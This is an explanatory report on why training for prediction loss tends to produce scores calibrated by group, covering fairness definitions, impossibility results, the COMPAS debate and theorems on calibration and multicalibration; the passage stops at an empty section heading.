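# Why ordinary machine-learning training tends to give scores that are calibrated by group, and whether that makes calibration redundant as a fairness standard

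## What do sufficiency and calibration by group require?

Calibration by group is a property of scores that estimate how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or developing a disease. A score is calibrated by group when its estimates match how often the outcome occurs in every group. For example, among people with a score of 0.3, 30% of the women and 30% of the men have the outcome. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people justly, count calibration by group and its close relative, sufficiency, among their basic criteria. Unlike rival criteria, these two often nearly hold when a developer trains a model only to predict well, without considering groups.

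### Setting and definitions

X stands for the features that a model can use, such as a loan applicant's income and payment history. A is the group a person belongs to, for instance by sex or race, and X may or may not reveal it. Y is the outcome, 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. R is the score, a number from 0 to 1 that the model computes as its estimate of the probability that Y = 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) lay out this setting in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They note that in this setting, nothing anyone does in response to the score can change Y. This is often untrue in practice. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may prevent it.

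A score satisfies **sufficiency** when, among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. For all groups a and b and every score value r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

Sufficiency is written Y ⊥ A | R, which means that the outcome Y is independent of the group A given the score R. Someone who knows a person's score learns nothing more about the outcome from learning the person's group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to want this property: where it fails, people from different groups with the same score have different chances of the outcome, so whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat them differently.

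**Calibration by group** fixes the common rate at the score itself. In every group a, a fraction r of the people with score r have the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Papers use these terms differently. For example, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "calibration" for what this report calls sufficiency.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because if the outcome rate among people with score r is r in every group, it is the same in every group. A sufficient score can fail to be calibrated, but only because of how its values are labelled. Suppose a score takes the values 0.1 and 0.9, and in both groups 20% of the people at 0.1 and 60% of the people at 0.9 have the outcome. The score is sufficient but badly calibrated, and relabelling 0.1 as 0.2 and 0.9 as 0.6 makes it calibrated in both groups.

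Barocas and colleagues prove that any score satisfying sufficiency can be relabelled so that it is calibrated by group. The relabelling replaces each score value r with ℓ(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a), the outcome rate at that value in some group a. Sufficiency guarantees that ℓ is the same for every group. Within any group, the members whose new score is q may have had different old scores, but at each of those old scores a fraction q of the group's members have the outcome, so a fraction q of them have it overall. The new score is therefore calibrated by group. The relabelling doesn't require knowing a person's group, and for most purposes sufficiency and calibration by group are interchangeable.

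Real scores meet either definition only approximately. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, measure the shortfall by the **sufficiency gap**,

E[ | P(Y = 1 | R) − P(Y = 1 | R, A) | ],

which is the difference between the outcome rate at a person's score and the outcome rate at that score within the person's own group, averaged over everyone. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and that 250 members of group a and 750 members of group b have a score of 0.6. If the outcome occurs in 75% of those from group a and 55% of those from group b, it occurs in 60% of them taken together. The score is then calibrated for the population as a whole and miscalibrated in both groups. The rate is off by 0.15 for 250 people and by 0.05 for 750. If the other 1,000 people's scores are exactly right, the sufficiency gap is 75/2,000, or about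 0.04.

A score with a gap of zero can still be uninformative. Liu and colleagues observe that a model that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated by group. People with the same score may also differ in ways that the groups under study do not capture. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced multicalibration, which is calibration within each of a large collection of groups that may overlap.

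Three other criteria recur in the debate:

- **Separation** holds when, among people with the same outcome, scores are distributed alike in every group (R ⊥ A | Y). For a yes-or-no decision this means equal error rates: an equal false positive rate, which is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome, and an equal false negative rate, which is the share missed among people who do.
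- **Independence** holds when scores are distributed alike in every group, whatever the outcomes (R ⊥ A). For decisions, it means that every group has the same selection rate.
- **Predictive parity** is sufficiency applied to a yes-or-no decision. The people selected have the outcome equally often in every group, and so do the people rejected. Chouldechova's version covers only the people selected.

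A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once a cutoff turns it into a decision. Suppose a score takes the values 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and a court flags everyone above 0.5. If 80% of the flagged people in one group score 0.6 and the rest score 0.9, 66% of them have the outcome. If the flagged people in another group are split equally between 0.6 and 0.9, 75% of them do. Being flagged therefore implies a different probability of the outcome in each group, even though each score implies the same probability in both. This problem does not arise if the score has only two values and the cutoff falls between them, because the flag then carries the same information as the score.

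### One calibrated score, two groups

In the example below, everyone scores either 0.2 or 0.6. In group a, 75% of members score 0.2 and 25% score 0.6, and in group b the proportions are the reverse. A decision-maker flags everyone who scores 0.6. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People at 0.2 | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 150 (20%) | 50 (20%) |
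| People at 0.6 | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, with the outcome | 150 (60%) | 450 (60%) |
| Base rate | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 700 (14%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| False negative rate | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The score is calibrated in both groups, the flag satisfies predictive parity, and the decision-maker applied one cutoff to everyone. Yet among people without the outcome, members of group b are about four times as likely to be flagged as members of group a. Among people with the outcome, half of group a are not flagged, compared with a tenth of group b. The error rates differ because most of group b has a score of 0.6, including most of those without the outcome.

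The averages show the same pattern. Among people without the outcome, the mean score is 0.26 in group a and 0.44 in group b. Among people with it, the means are 0.40 and 0.56. The overall means are 0.3 and 0.5, so independence fails too. This is unavoidable when base rates differ, because the average of a calibrated score within a group always equals the group's base rate.

### Why sufficiency and separation conflict

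No cleverer choice of score would have removed the disparity in the example. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, sufficiency and separation cannot both hold. For a yes-or-no decision the proof takes a few lines. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate (the share flagged among people who have the outcome) and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of flagged people who have the outcome, known as the positive predictive value, is

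PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Suppose separation holds, so that TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and suppose neither is zero. The only quantity on the right that still varies between groups is p, and PPV rises with p. Groups with different base rates therefore have different predictive values, which contradicts sufficiency. A rule that makes no false positives escapes the argument, because its PPV is 1 everywhere. A rule that flags nobody who has the outcome also escapes this step, and for that case Barocas and colleagues compare the people left unflagged, whose outcome rates then differ. (A rule that is wrong about every single person is an exception, but swapping its labels makes it perfect.)

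Chouldechova solves the same relation for the false positive rate, with FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the example, PPV is 0.6 in both groups, so the middle factor is two thirds for each. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.43 in group a and 1 in group b. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping PPV at 0.6, the decision-maker would have to miss a far larger share of the people who have the outcome in group b than in group a, so the false negative rates would differ instead.

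Kleinberg and colleagues prove the result for scores with any number of values, and they need less than full separation. They ask only that the average score among people without the outcome, x, be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score among people with it, y. In a calibrated score the group average equals the base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or x + p(y − x) = p. Subtracting this equation for one group from the same equation for the other leaves

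(p_a − p_b)(y − x) = p_a − p_b.

Either the base rates are equal, or y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the second case requires y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The paper also shows that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Later work generalises the theorem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency, and any score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to outcomes with more than two classes, such as credit tiers. Independence and separation can then hold together under very specific conditions, but separation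 and sufficiency still conflict.

The theorem applies only when both criteria concern the same object, either the score or the decision, a limit that summaries often miss. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50 people and base rates of 80% and 20%. In both groups, a classifier flags everyone with the outcome and a fifth of those without it, so the error rates are equal. Flagged people score 40/42 in the first group and 10/18 in the second, and unflagged people score 0, so the score is calibrated by group. The score still fails separation, because people with the outcome average 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. Such cases are fragile, because the two groups' trade-offs between true and false positives must coincide at the chosen cutoffs.

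### From test bias to COMPAS

The property first served as a standard of fairness in educational testing, in the 1960s. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, critics asked whether standardised tests broke the new law. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report that became a journal article in 1968, defined bias using one line that predicts college grades from test scores, fitted to all students together. The test is biased for members of a subgroup if the line makes "consistent nonzero errors" about them, predicting grades that are regularly too high or too low. This standard of no bias is close to sufficiency, restricted to straight-line prediction, because it requires that group membership not improve the forecast once the score is known.

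Cleary applied the criterion to the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three racially integrated colleges. The regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges, but they did at the one in the southwest. There the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by this definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, report that later, larger studies also found overprediction, and add that the grades may be more biased than the test.

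According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Robert Thorndike and others soon objected that Cleary's criterion ignored the unequal error rates that appear when base rates differ. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed be the same in each group. Richard Darlington proved the same year that this criterion conflicts with Cleary's unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Interest in statistical definitions of test fairness collapsed after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, later called the research "ultimately disappointing" because it produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

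The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had such a score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants scored below 5. The journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

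Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates, and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own tables gave the company some support, showing that 63% of higher-risk Black defendants and 59% of higher-risk white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also disputed the finding of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Chouldechova found the tool approximately calibrated by race in the same data.

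Both sides had described the scores correctly. In Chouldechova's sample, the reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. By the formula above, a hypothetical tool with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups would have false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The difference in base rates alone can therefore produce a disparity nearly as large as the one ProPublica reported. Whether such a disparity wrongs anyone is a moral question that this calculation does not answer. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars had independently found the incompatibility. Broward County told the journalists that it had not changed how it used the scores.

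Much of this debate treated calibration by group as something a developer has to enforce. Liu and colleagues challenged that assumption with a theorem that ties a score's sufficiency gap to how well it predicts, and Barocas and colleagues write that sufficiency "often comes for free" with standard practice. Their claims raise two questions. The first, which is both mathematical and empirical, is why training for prediction alone tends to produce sufficiency, and when it doesn't. The second is whether sufficiency is useful as a standard. If developers get it without trying, a regulator who requires it may change very little, and the requirement may not protect anyone.

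## Why does minimising prediction loss produce scores calibrated by group?

To train a model, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes and runs an algorithm that searches for the score function with the lowest average loss on them. The loss is a penalty for each person that grows as the score moves away from what happened. This procedure pushes scores towards calibration within groups, even though no part of it refers to groups, because the usual losses are lowest on average at the true probabilities and because a miscalibrated score can be corrected in a way that lowers the loss.

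### Proper losses

A loss is **proper** if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Suppose a person has the outcome with probability q and the model gives a score of v. Under squared loss, (Y − v)², the expected penalty is

q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the score, and (v − q)² is zero only at v = q. For a person whose true probability is 0.3, a score of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.21 and a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.3.

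Log loss charges −log v if the outcome occurs and −log(1 − v) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −q log v − (1 − q) log(1 − v), and its slope in v is

(v − q) / (v(1 − v)).

The slope is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at v = q. Minimising average log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed outcomes are most probable.

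Some natural-looking losses are not proper. Under absolute error, |Y − v|, the expected penalty is q + (1 − 2q)v. This is a straight line in v, so the best score is 0 for anyone whose true probability q is below one half and 1 for anyone whose q is above it. A developer who minimised absolute error would get scores close to yes-or-no predictions rather than probabilities.

### The best possible score is calibrated in every group

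Because a proper loss is lowest at the true probability for each person, no score has a lower expected loss than R\* = P(Y = 1 | X, A), the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group. This best possible score is also calibrated by group. The proof uses the tower property of conditional expectation, which states that averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once:

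E[Y | R\*, A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | R\*, A ] = E[R\* | R\*, A] = R\*.

In a lending example, women whose best possible score is 0.3 may have very different incomes and payment histories. But among these women, 30% of those with each combination of features default, so 30% of all women with that score default. The same holds for men.

Liu and colleagues point out that the proof also covers cruder scores, such as P(Y = 1 | Φ(X), A), where Φ is any summary of the features. A lender who looked only at income bracket and sex, and gave each combination its true default rate, would have a calibrated score that ignored most of the available information. Calibration by group depends more on whether the score uses A. A score that uses only X, P(Y = 1 | X), is calibrated within every group that the features identify, as *Classification* notes, but generally not within other groups.

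All of this describes an ideal case. With more than a few features, there are far more combinations of feature values than people in any dataset, so developers can't estimate the true probability for each combination separately. They choose a family of models, such as logistic regressions or neural networks, and search within it. That family may not contain the best possible score or anything close to it, which raises the question of how well calibrated the resulting score will be.

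### What logistic regression guarantees

For one common family, part of the answer follows from calculus. A logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a number t and converts it to a score by the S-shaped curve R = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Suppose the features include a group indicator, which is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else, with weight c. Written in terms of t, the log loss for one person is log(1 + e^t) − Yt, and its slope in t is R − Y. Raising c by a small amount raises t by the same amount for every member of group a and changes nobody else's score. At the maximum-likelihood solution the total slope in c must be zero, so

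Σ (R_i − Y_i) = 0, summed over the members of group a.

The scores in the group therefore add up to the number of members who had the outcome. If 300 of 1,000 members in the training data defaulted, the 1,000 scores average exactly 0.3, even if the model fits poorly in other respects. The same is true of every group with its own indicator. The match is only approximate in new data, because the sample will differ.

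The condition also holds only if the developer puts no penalty on the indicator's weight, c. Developers often penalise large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. If the developer adds λc² to the total log loss, the condition becomes Σ (Y_i − R_i) = 2λc. Scores are then too low on average for a group with a positive weight and too high for a group with a negative weight.

A score can be correct on average for a group without being calibrated. Suppose half of a group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.6, while the outcome rates at those scores are 30% and 50%. The average score and the average outcome rate are both 40%, but neither score matches its outcome rate. If the same two scores are accurate in another group, sufficiency fails even though both groups' averages are correct.

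The shortfall can be large even without groups. The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, states that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) reply that this is not true in general, and give a counterexample with one feature, x. Half of the people lack the outcome, and their values of x are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have it, with values spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve cannot follow these steps. The best-fitting one passes through about 0.81 at x = 1, so people just below that point get a score of about 0.8 when their true chance is 50%. A logistic regression could instead give everyone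 a score of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but this has a higher loss, so training does not select it.

Minimising a proper loss over a restricted family of scores can thus select a miscalibrated score even when the family contains a calibrated one. Researchers have found two kinds of condition that rule this out. One requires the model to be close to the best possible score, and the other requires only that no simple correction would improve the model.

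### Low excess risk implies small gaps

Liu and colleagues take the first route. Their theorem uses the excess risk, which is how much larger a model's expected loss is than that of the best possible score. It bounds the sufficiency gap and also the **calibration gap**, E[ | R − P(Y = 1 | R, A) | ], which is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate at that score in the person's group. For any score computed from the features, both gaps are at most

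4 √(excess risk / κ).

Moving a score away from the true probability must raise the expected loss by at least the constant κ times the squared distance between them. For squared loss, κ is 1. For log loss with natural logarithms, it is 2, by Pinsker's inequality (the paper gives 2/log 2, which fits logarithms to base 2). The theorem applies however the developer obtained the score, and the model does not need group membership as an input, although the benchmark R\* uses it.

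For squared loss, the derivation is short and also gives a better constant. As shown above, using a score R instead of the true R\* raises the expected squared loss by (R − R\*)². Averaged over everyone, the excess risk is therefore E[(R − R\*)²].

Now let D be the miscalibration at a person's score within the person's group, D = P(Y = 1 | R, A) − R. By the tower property, the outcome rate among people with a given score and group equals the average of their true probabilities, so D is the average of R\* − R among those people. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so the average size of D cannot exceed the average size of the individual errors:

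calibration gap = E|D| ≤ E|R\* − R| ≤ √E[(R\* − R)²] = √(excess risk).

The last inequality holds because an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square.

The same bound holds for the sufficiency gap. At a given score, the outcome rate for all groups together differs from R by the average of D over the people with that score. The sufficiency gap is therefore the average distance between D and its mean among people with the same score. This average is at most the standard deviation of D around those means, which is at most the root mean square of D, and that is at most √(excess risk). For other losses that meet the theorem's conditions, the same argument gives √(excess risk / κ), so the factor of 4 in the original proof is unnecessary.

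With squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0025, both gaps are at most 0.05. The theorem as stated would allow 0.2.

Averages over everyone can hide large errors in a small group. In the worst case all of the model's error falls on that group. If it makes up 10% of people, the mean squared error among its members could be 0.0025/0.1 = 0.025, and the gap within the group could reach √0.025, or about 0.16. In general the bound for a single group is

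√( excess risk / (κ × P(A = a)) ),

which Liu and colleagues state with an extra factor of 2. For a group of 1% the same excess risk would permit a gap of 0.5, at which point the guarantee is practically empty.

The square root weakens these guarantees, because reducing the gap tenfold requires reducing the excess risk a hundredfold. Liu and colleagues prove that no better rate is possible in general. They represent each person as a point X on a circle of radius 1 and set the probability of the outcome to 1/2 + ⟨θ, X⟩/4, where θ is an unknown direction and ⟨θ, X⟩ measures how far the person lies in that direction. The probability is 3/4 for a person exactly in direction θ and 1/4 for a person directly opposite. A randomly chosen line through the centre divides the circle into two groups. A learning algorithm that is given this form only has to estimate θ from n people.

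The estimated direction will be slightly off, so two people who mirror each other across it get the same score but have different true probabilities. Sufficiency fails where the dividing line puts such people in different groups. If the line runs along the estimated direction, an error of 10 degrees produces a sufficiency gap of about 0.028. The excess risk is about 0.00095, with a square root of 0.031, so the bound derived above is nearly exact here.

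In this problem, ordinary training on a sample of n people reaches an excess risk of order 1/n, but the gap is still at least of order 1/√n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. This lower bound applies to every algorithm that outputs a score of the same linear form, including one designed for fairness. In a variant of the construction where the smallest group has share p, the lower bound for single groups is of order 1/√(pn). Since pn is the expected number of people from the smallest group in the sample, that group's own sample size sets the limit. For a group that makes up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 people, the rate is the same as for a sample of 100.

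The theorem explains why good models tend to be calibrated by group, but a developer cannot check whether its condition holds, because computing the excess risk requires knowing the best possible score. The excess risk may also stay large when data are scarce, the model family is too simple or group membership is hard to infer from the features. A score can also be calibrated by group without being close to the best possible score. For example, a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated by group.

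### When no simple adjustment lowers the loss

Błasiok and colleagues look for a condition that a mediocre model could also meet. They start with calibration in the population as a whole. A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true probability is the only way to minimise its expected value. Under such a loss, a score is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its values lowers the expected loss.

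Suppose that 60% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. Changing their score to 0.6 lowers their average squared loss by 0.1², or 0.01. Any miscalibrated score can be improved in the same way, by replacing it with the outcome rate among the people who receive it. Conversely, if the outcome rate at every score v is already v, giving everyone at that score a different number can't lower the loss. The overall loss may still be far from its minimum, because a better model could separate the people at 0.7 into high-risk and low-risk cases, which calibration doesn't require.

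A decision tree, for example, sorts people into leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same score. Relabelling the scores only changes the numbers on the leaves, so the result is a tree of the same shape. If training has found the best numbers for the leaves, no relabelling can lower the loss and the tree is calibrated, at least when there are enough data for the training loss to reflect the true loss. By contrast, bending logistic regression's S-shaped curve to fit the steps in the counterexample would lower the loss, but the bent curve would no longer be a logistic regression, so training can't produce it.

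Neural networks fall in between. A few extra layers can carry out smooth adjustments of a score, but not arbitrary jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a version for smooth adjustments, which uses two quantities:

- The **post-processing gap** is the largest reduction in expected squared loss from changing each score R to R + η(R), where the adjustment η may not change faster than the score itself and the new score must stay between 0 and 1.
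- The **smooth calibration error** is the largest value of E[(Y − R) η(R)] over all such η with values between −1 and 1. It measures how strongly the model's errors correlate with a smooth function of its own score, and it is zero exactly when the score is calibrated.

Their theorem states that for every score and every population,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

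To prove the left-hand inequality, let β = E[(Y − R) η(R)] be the correlation of any allowed η with the errors. Changing the score to R + βη(R) changes the expected squared loss by −2β² + β²E[η(R)²]. Since η lies between −1 and 1, the loss falls by at least β². If the new score leaves the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end does not increase the loss. The right-hand inequality holds because adding η to the score reduces the loss by 2E[(Y − R) η(R)] − E[η(R)²], which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

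If no smooth adjustment can lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, regardless of its excess risk. The result for log loss has the same form, but the adjustments are made to the log-odds instead of the score, and the constants are 2 and 4.

The smooth measure is less strict than the usual one, which is the average distance between the score and the outcome rate at that score. Suppose that half of a population is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and everyone scores 0.5. This score is perfectly calibrated. If a developer moves the first half to 0.501 and the second half to 0.499, the outcome rates at the two scores are 100% and 0%, and the usual measure jumps from 0 to about 0.5. The smooth calibration error barely changes, because no smooth adjustment can treat 0.499 and 0.501 very differently. This stability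 makes the theorem possible, but it also means that the guarantee does not rule out miscalibration that varies sharply between neighbouring scores.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that if the developer minimises the loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, no smooth adjustment can then lower the loss by more than λ. The proof assumes that every smooth adjustment keeps the model within the family and adds at most 1 to its complexity. An adjustment that lowered the loss by more than λ would therefore also lower the penalised total, which is already at its minimum. This limits the smooth calibration error to at most √λ. For networks trained in the ordinary way, they offer only a heuristic argument that the people who built a state-of-the-art network would have added another layer if doing so noticeably reduced the loss on new data.

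The heuristic helps to explain why some networks are better calibrated than others. Many image classifiers of the 2010s were poorly calibrated although their developers had minimised log loss. Calibration depends on the loss on new cases, which was not necessarily low because those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly. Later networks trained on very large datasets can memorise much less of their data, and they tend to be better calibrated.

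The theorem assumes the developer can measure the loss on the entire population. Futami and Nitanda's *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) extends the analysis to specific algorithms and finite samples. It bounds the smooth calibration error in the population by the error in the training data plus a term that grows with the richness of the model family and shrinks with the sample size. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and are a standard choice for tabular data, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds of training and, up to logarithmic factors, 1/ε² examples. The proof requires each tree to be at least as deep as the number of features, which is much deeper than the trees developers normally use. The results for kernel boosting and two-layer neural networks assume that the features cleanly separate the two outcomes in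 the training data. Loan default and reoffending, which are central to fairness debates, are rarely predictable enough to meet this assumption.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in language models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they asked whether a model trained only to predict the next word fragment is also calibrated about the meaning of its answers. They posed each question many times, grouped the replies that meant the same thing, and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

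They prove that a model has this kind of calibration exactly when no adjustment of a certain class would lower its loss. One such adjustment is making every version of the favoured answer less likely whenever confidence is 70%. They then argue, partly by conjecture, that training removes any improvement that is easy to learn, and that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This implies that models should lose their calibration when developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which no longer minimises a proper loss, or when the models reason at length before answering, which makes the answer hard to predict in advance. Experiments on four datasets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, matched both predictions. Models that had only learned to predict text were reliably calibrated when they answered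 in a word or a sentence, and the others were not. The study doesn't cover groups of people, but it supports the idea that calibration comes from the loss and from what a model can easily learn, and that it can disappear when either changes.

### From overall calibration to groups

A score can pass the test of relabelling and still violate sufficiency. In the earlier example, a score of 0.6 is right overall but wrong in both groups. No adjustment that depends only on the score lowers the loss, but one that also depends on the group does. Giving the 250 members of group a 0.75 and the 750 members of group b 0.55 lowers the average squared loss in the population of 2,000 by 0.00375. Training therefore produces calibration by group only if it leaves no adjustment based on both score and group that would lower the loss further.

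Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, a companion to the paper on proper losses, show that neural networks can do this. They represent each possible correction by an auditor, a function c(X, R) with values between −1 and 1. For example, an auditor might equal 1 for members of a group who score near 0.6 and 0 for everyone else. The score is multicalibrated up to an error γ if |E[c(X, R)(Y − R)]| ≤ γ for every auditor in a chosen collection. Here the collection is every such function that a network with k nodes, or computing units, can calculate.

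The theorem applies to a network with n nodes whose expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest that any network of that size can reach. For any α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, such a network is multicalibrated up to an error of √(α + ε), even if it is far from the best possible score.

In the proof, if an auditor finds an error of β, changing the score to R + βc(X, R) lowers the squared loss by at least β², by the same calculation as before. A network can make this change by adding the auditor's k nodes and 2 more to keep the score between 0 and 1. So if a network is badly miscalibrated, some network with k + 2 more nodes has a noticeably lower loss. The lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1, never rises as networks grow and never falls below 0, so it can drop by more than α over a step of k + 2 nodes at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size,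 adding k + 2 nodes reduces the lowest achievable loss by at most α, so a badly miscalibrated network must have a higher loss than the best network of its own size.

With auditors of 100 nodes and α = 0.0001, the error at a favourable size is at most 0.01 if training is perfect. At most 1,020,000 sizes are unfavourable, which is about 1% of sizes up to 100 million. A developer can avoid them by adding a small penalty for each node to the loss and setting the size through training.

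The error of 0.01 is an average over the whole population, so it allows an average miscalibration of up to 0.1 within a group that makes up 10% of people. The guarantee is again weakest for small groups. The argument does not apply to linear models, including logistic regression, because they are too limited. Minimising a proper loss over them guarantees only multiaccuracy, the correct group averages derived earlier.

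Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". The theorem describes what networks can represent and what a network with nearly minimal loss would look like. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use to train networks, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power. Its guarantee covers only groups that an auditor can identify from the features, which may not include race, and it does not specify how large k should be. Multicalibration is also only one of several notions of fairness.

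Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, criticise the result as non-constructive because it assumes a way to minimise loss over a class of networks that nobody can search exhaustively. They propose a procedure that runs on standard software instead. A developer takes an existing model and trains a collection of small decision trees to correct it, again by minimising squared loss. Each tree splits people once by the model's score and once by group membership, so the trees can make the kind of correction that helped in the example above. If running the procedure a second time would lower the loss by at most δ, the multicalibration error is at most √δ, apart from rounding. In their tests on census, image and text data, a second run brought almost no improvement, so the condition held.

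In the same tests, Jin and colleagues found that ordinary training alone often left the original models short of multicalibration. The models for census data were linear, and theory gives no reason to expect linear models to succeed, but those for images and text were neural networks. The additional step also minimised prediction loss, but the developer named the groups and gave the model a direct way to use them. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if a team training a large network finds a group for which the model is miscalibrated, correcting this will also lower the loss, so checking calibration by group is compatible with the team's ordinary goal.

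## When does ordinary training fail to give sufficiency?

The sufficiency gap is at most the square root of the excess risk (under squared loss), so a large gap can occur only if a model predicts noticeably worse than the best possible score. Liu and colleagues divide this excess risk into three parts for a model that does not use group membership. With L for the expected squared loss,

excess risk = [L(R) − L(R_F)] + [L(R_F) − L(R_X)] + E[Var(R\* | X)].

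R is the trained score, R_F is the best score in the family of models the developer searches, and R_X = P(Y = 1 | X) is the best score computable from the features without knowing the group.

- **Estimation error**, L(R) − L(R_F), arises because the developer has a limited sample. More data reduces it.
- **Approximation error**, L(R_F) − L(R_X), arises because the family is too simple. More data doesn't help, but a larger family does, although it usually needs more data to keep the estimation error down.
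- **Missing group information**, E[Var(R\* | X)], is the variation in the true probability between groups among people with the same features. Neither more data nor a larger model reduces it. Better features can, and it is zero if the group itself is one of the features.

Each part allows a gap without making one certain, because errors in opposite directions can cancel among people with the same score and group.

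### Too little data or too simple a model

Suppose a flexible model learns a group's outcome rate from 20 people, and the true rate is 30%. The sample rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if the model learns from 2,000 people. The direction of this error is random, so another sample could reverse which group's scores are too high.

Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on samples of increasing size from a standard dataset of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, averaging the results over ten random draws. As the samples grew, the prediction loss and the sufficiency gap both fell, and the gap between racial groups approached zero. When they instead removed features from the model, the loss and the gap both rose.

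Approximation error can remain even if the model uses group membership. Suppose a missed payment raises the default rate from 10% to 50% in group a, but only from 20% to 40% in group b. The groups are equally large, and half of each has missed a payment. A linear model with one weight for the missed payment and one for the group can't represent an effect that differs between groups. Its best fit under squared loss assigns a score of 0.15 to people who haven't missed a payment and 0.45 to people who have, so every score differs by 0.05 from the true default rate. A model that allows the effect of a missed payment to depend on the group removes this error.

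If group b makes up only 5% of the population, the simple model's best fit moves towards the pattern in group a. Its scores become 0.105 and 0.495, which are off by 0.005 in group a and by 0.095 in group b. The excess risk falls to about a fifth of its earlier value, even though the error in group b almost doubles. Training on average loss thus tends to give members of a small group scores that suit majority members with the same features.

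### Group differences that the features do not capture

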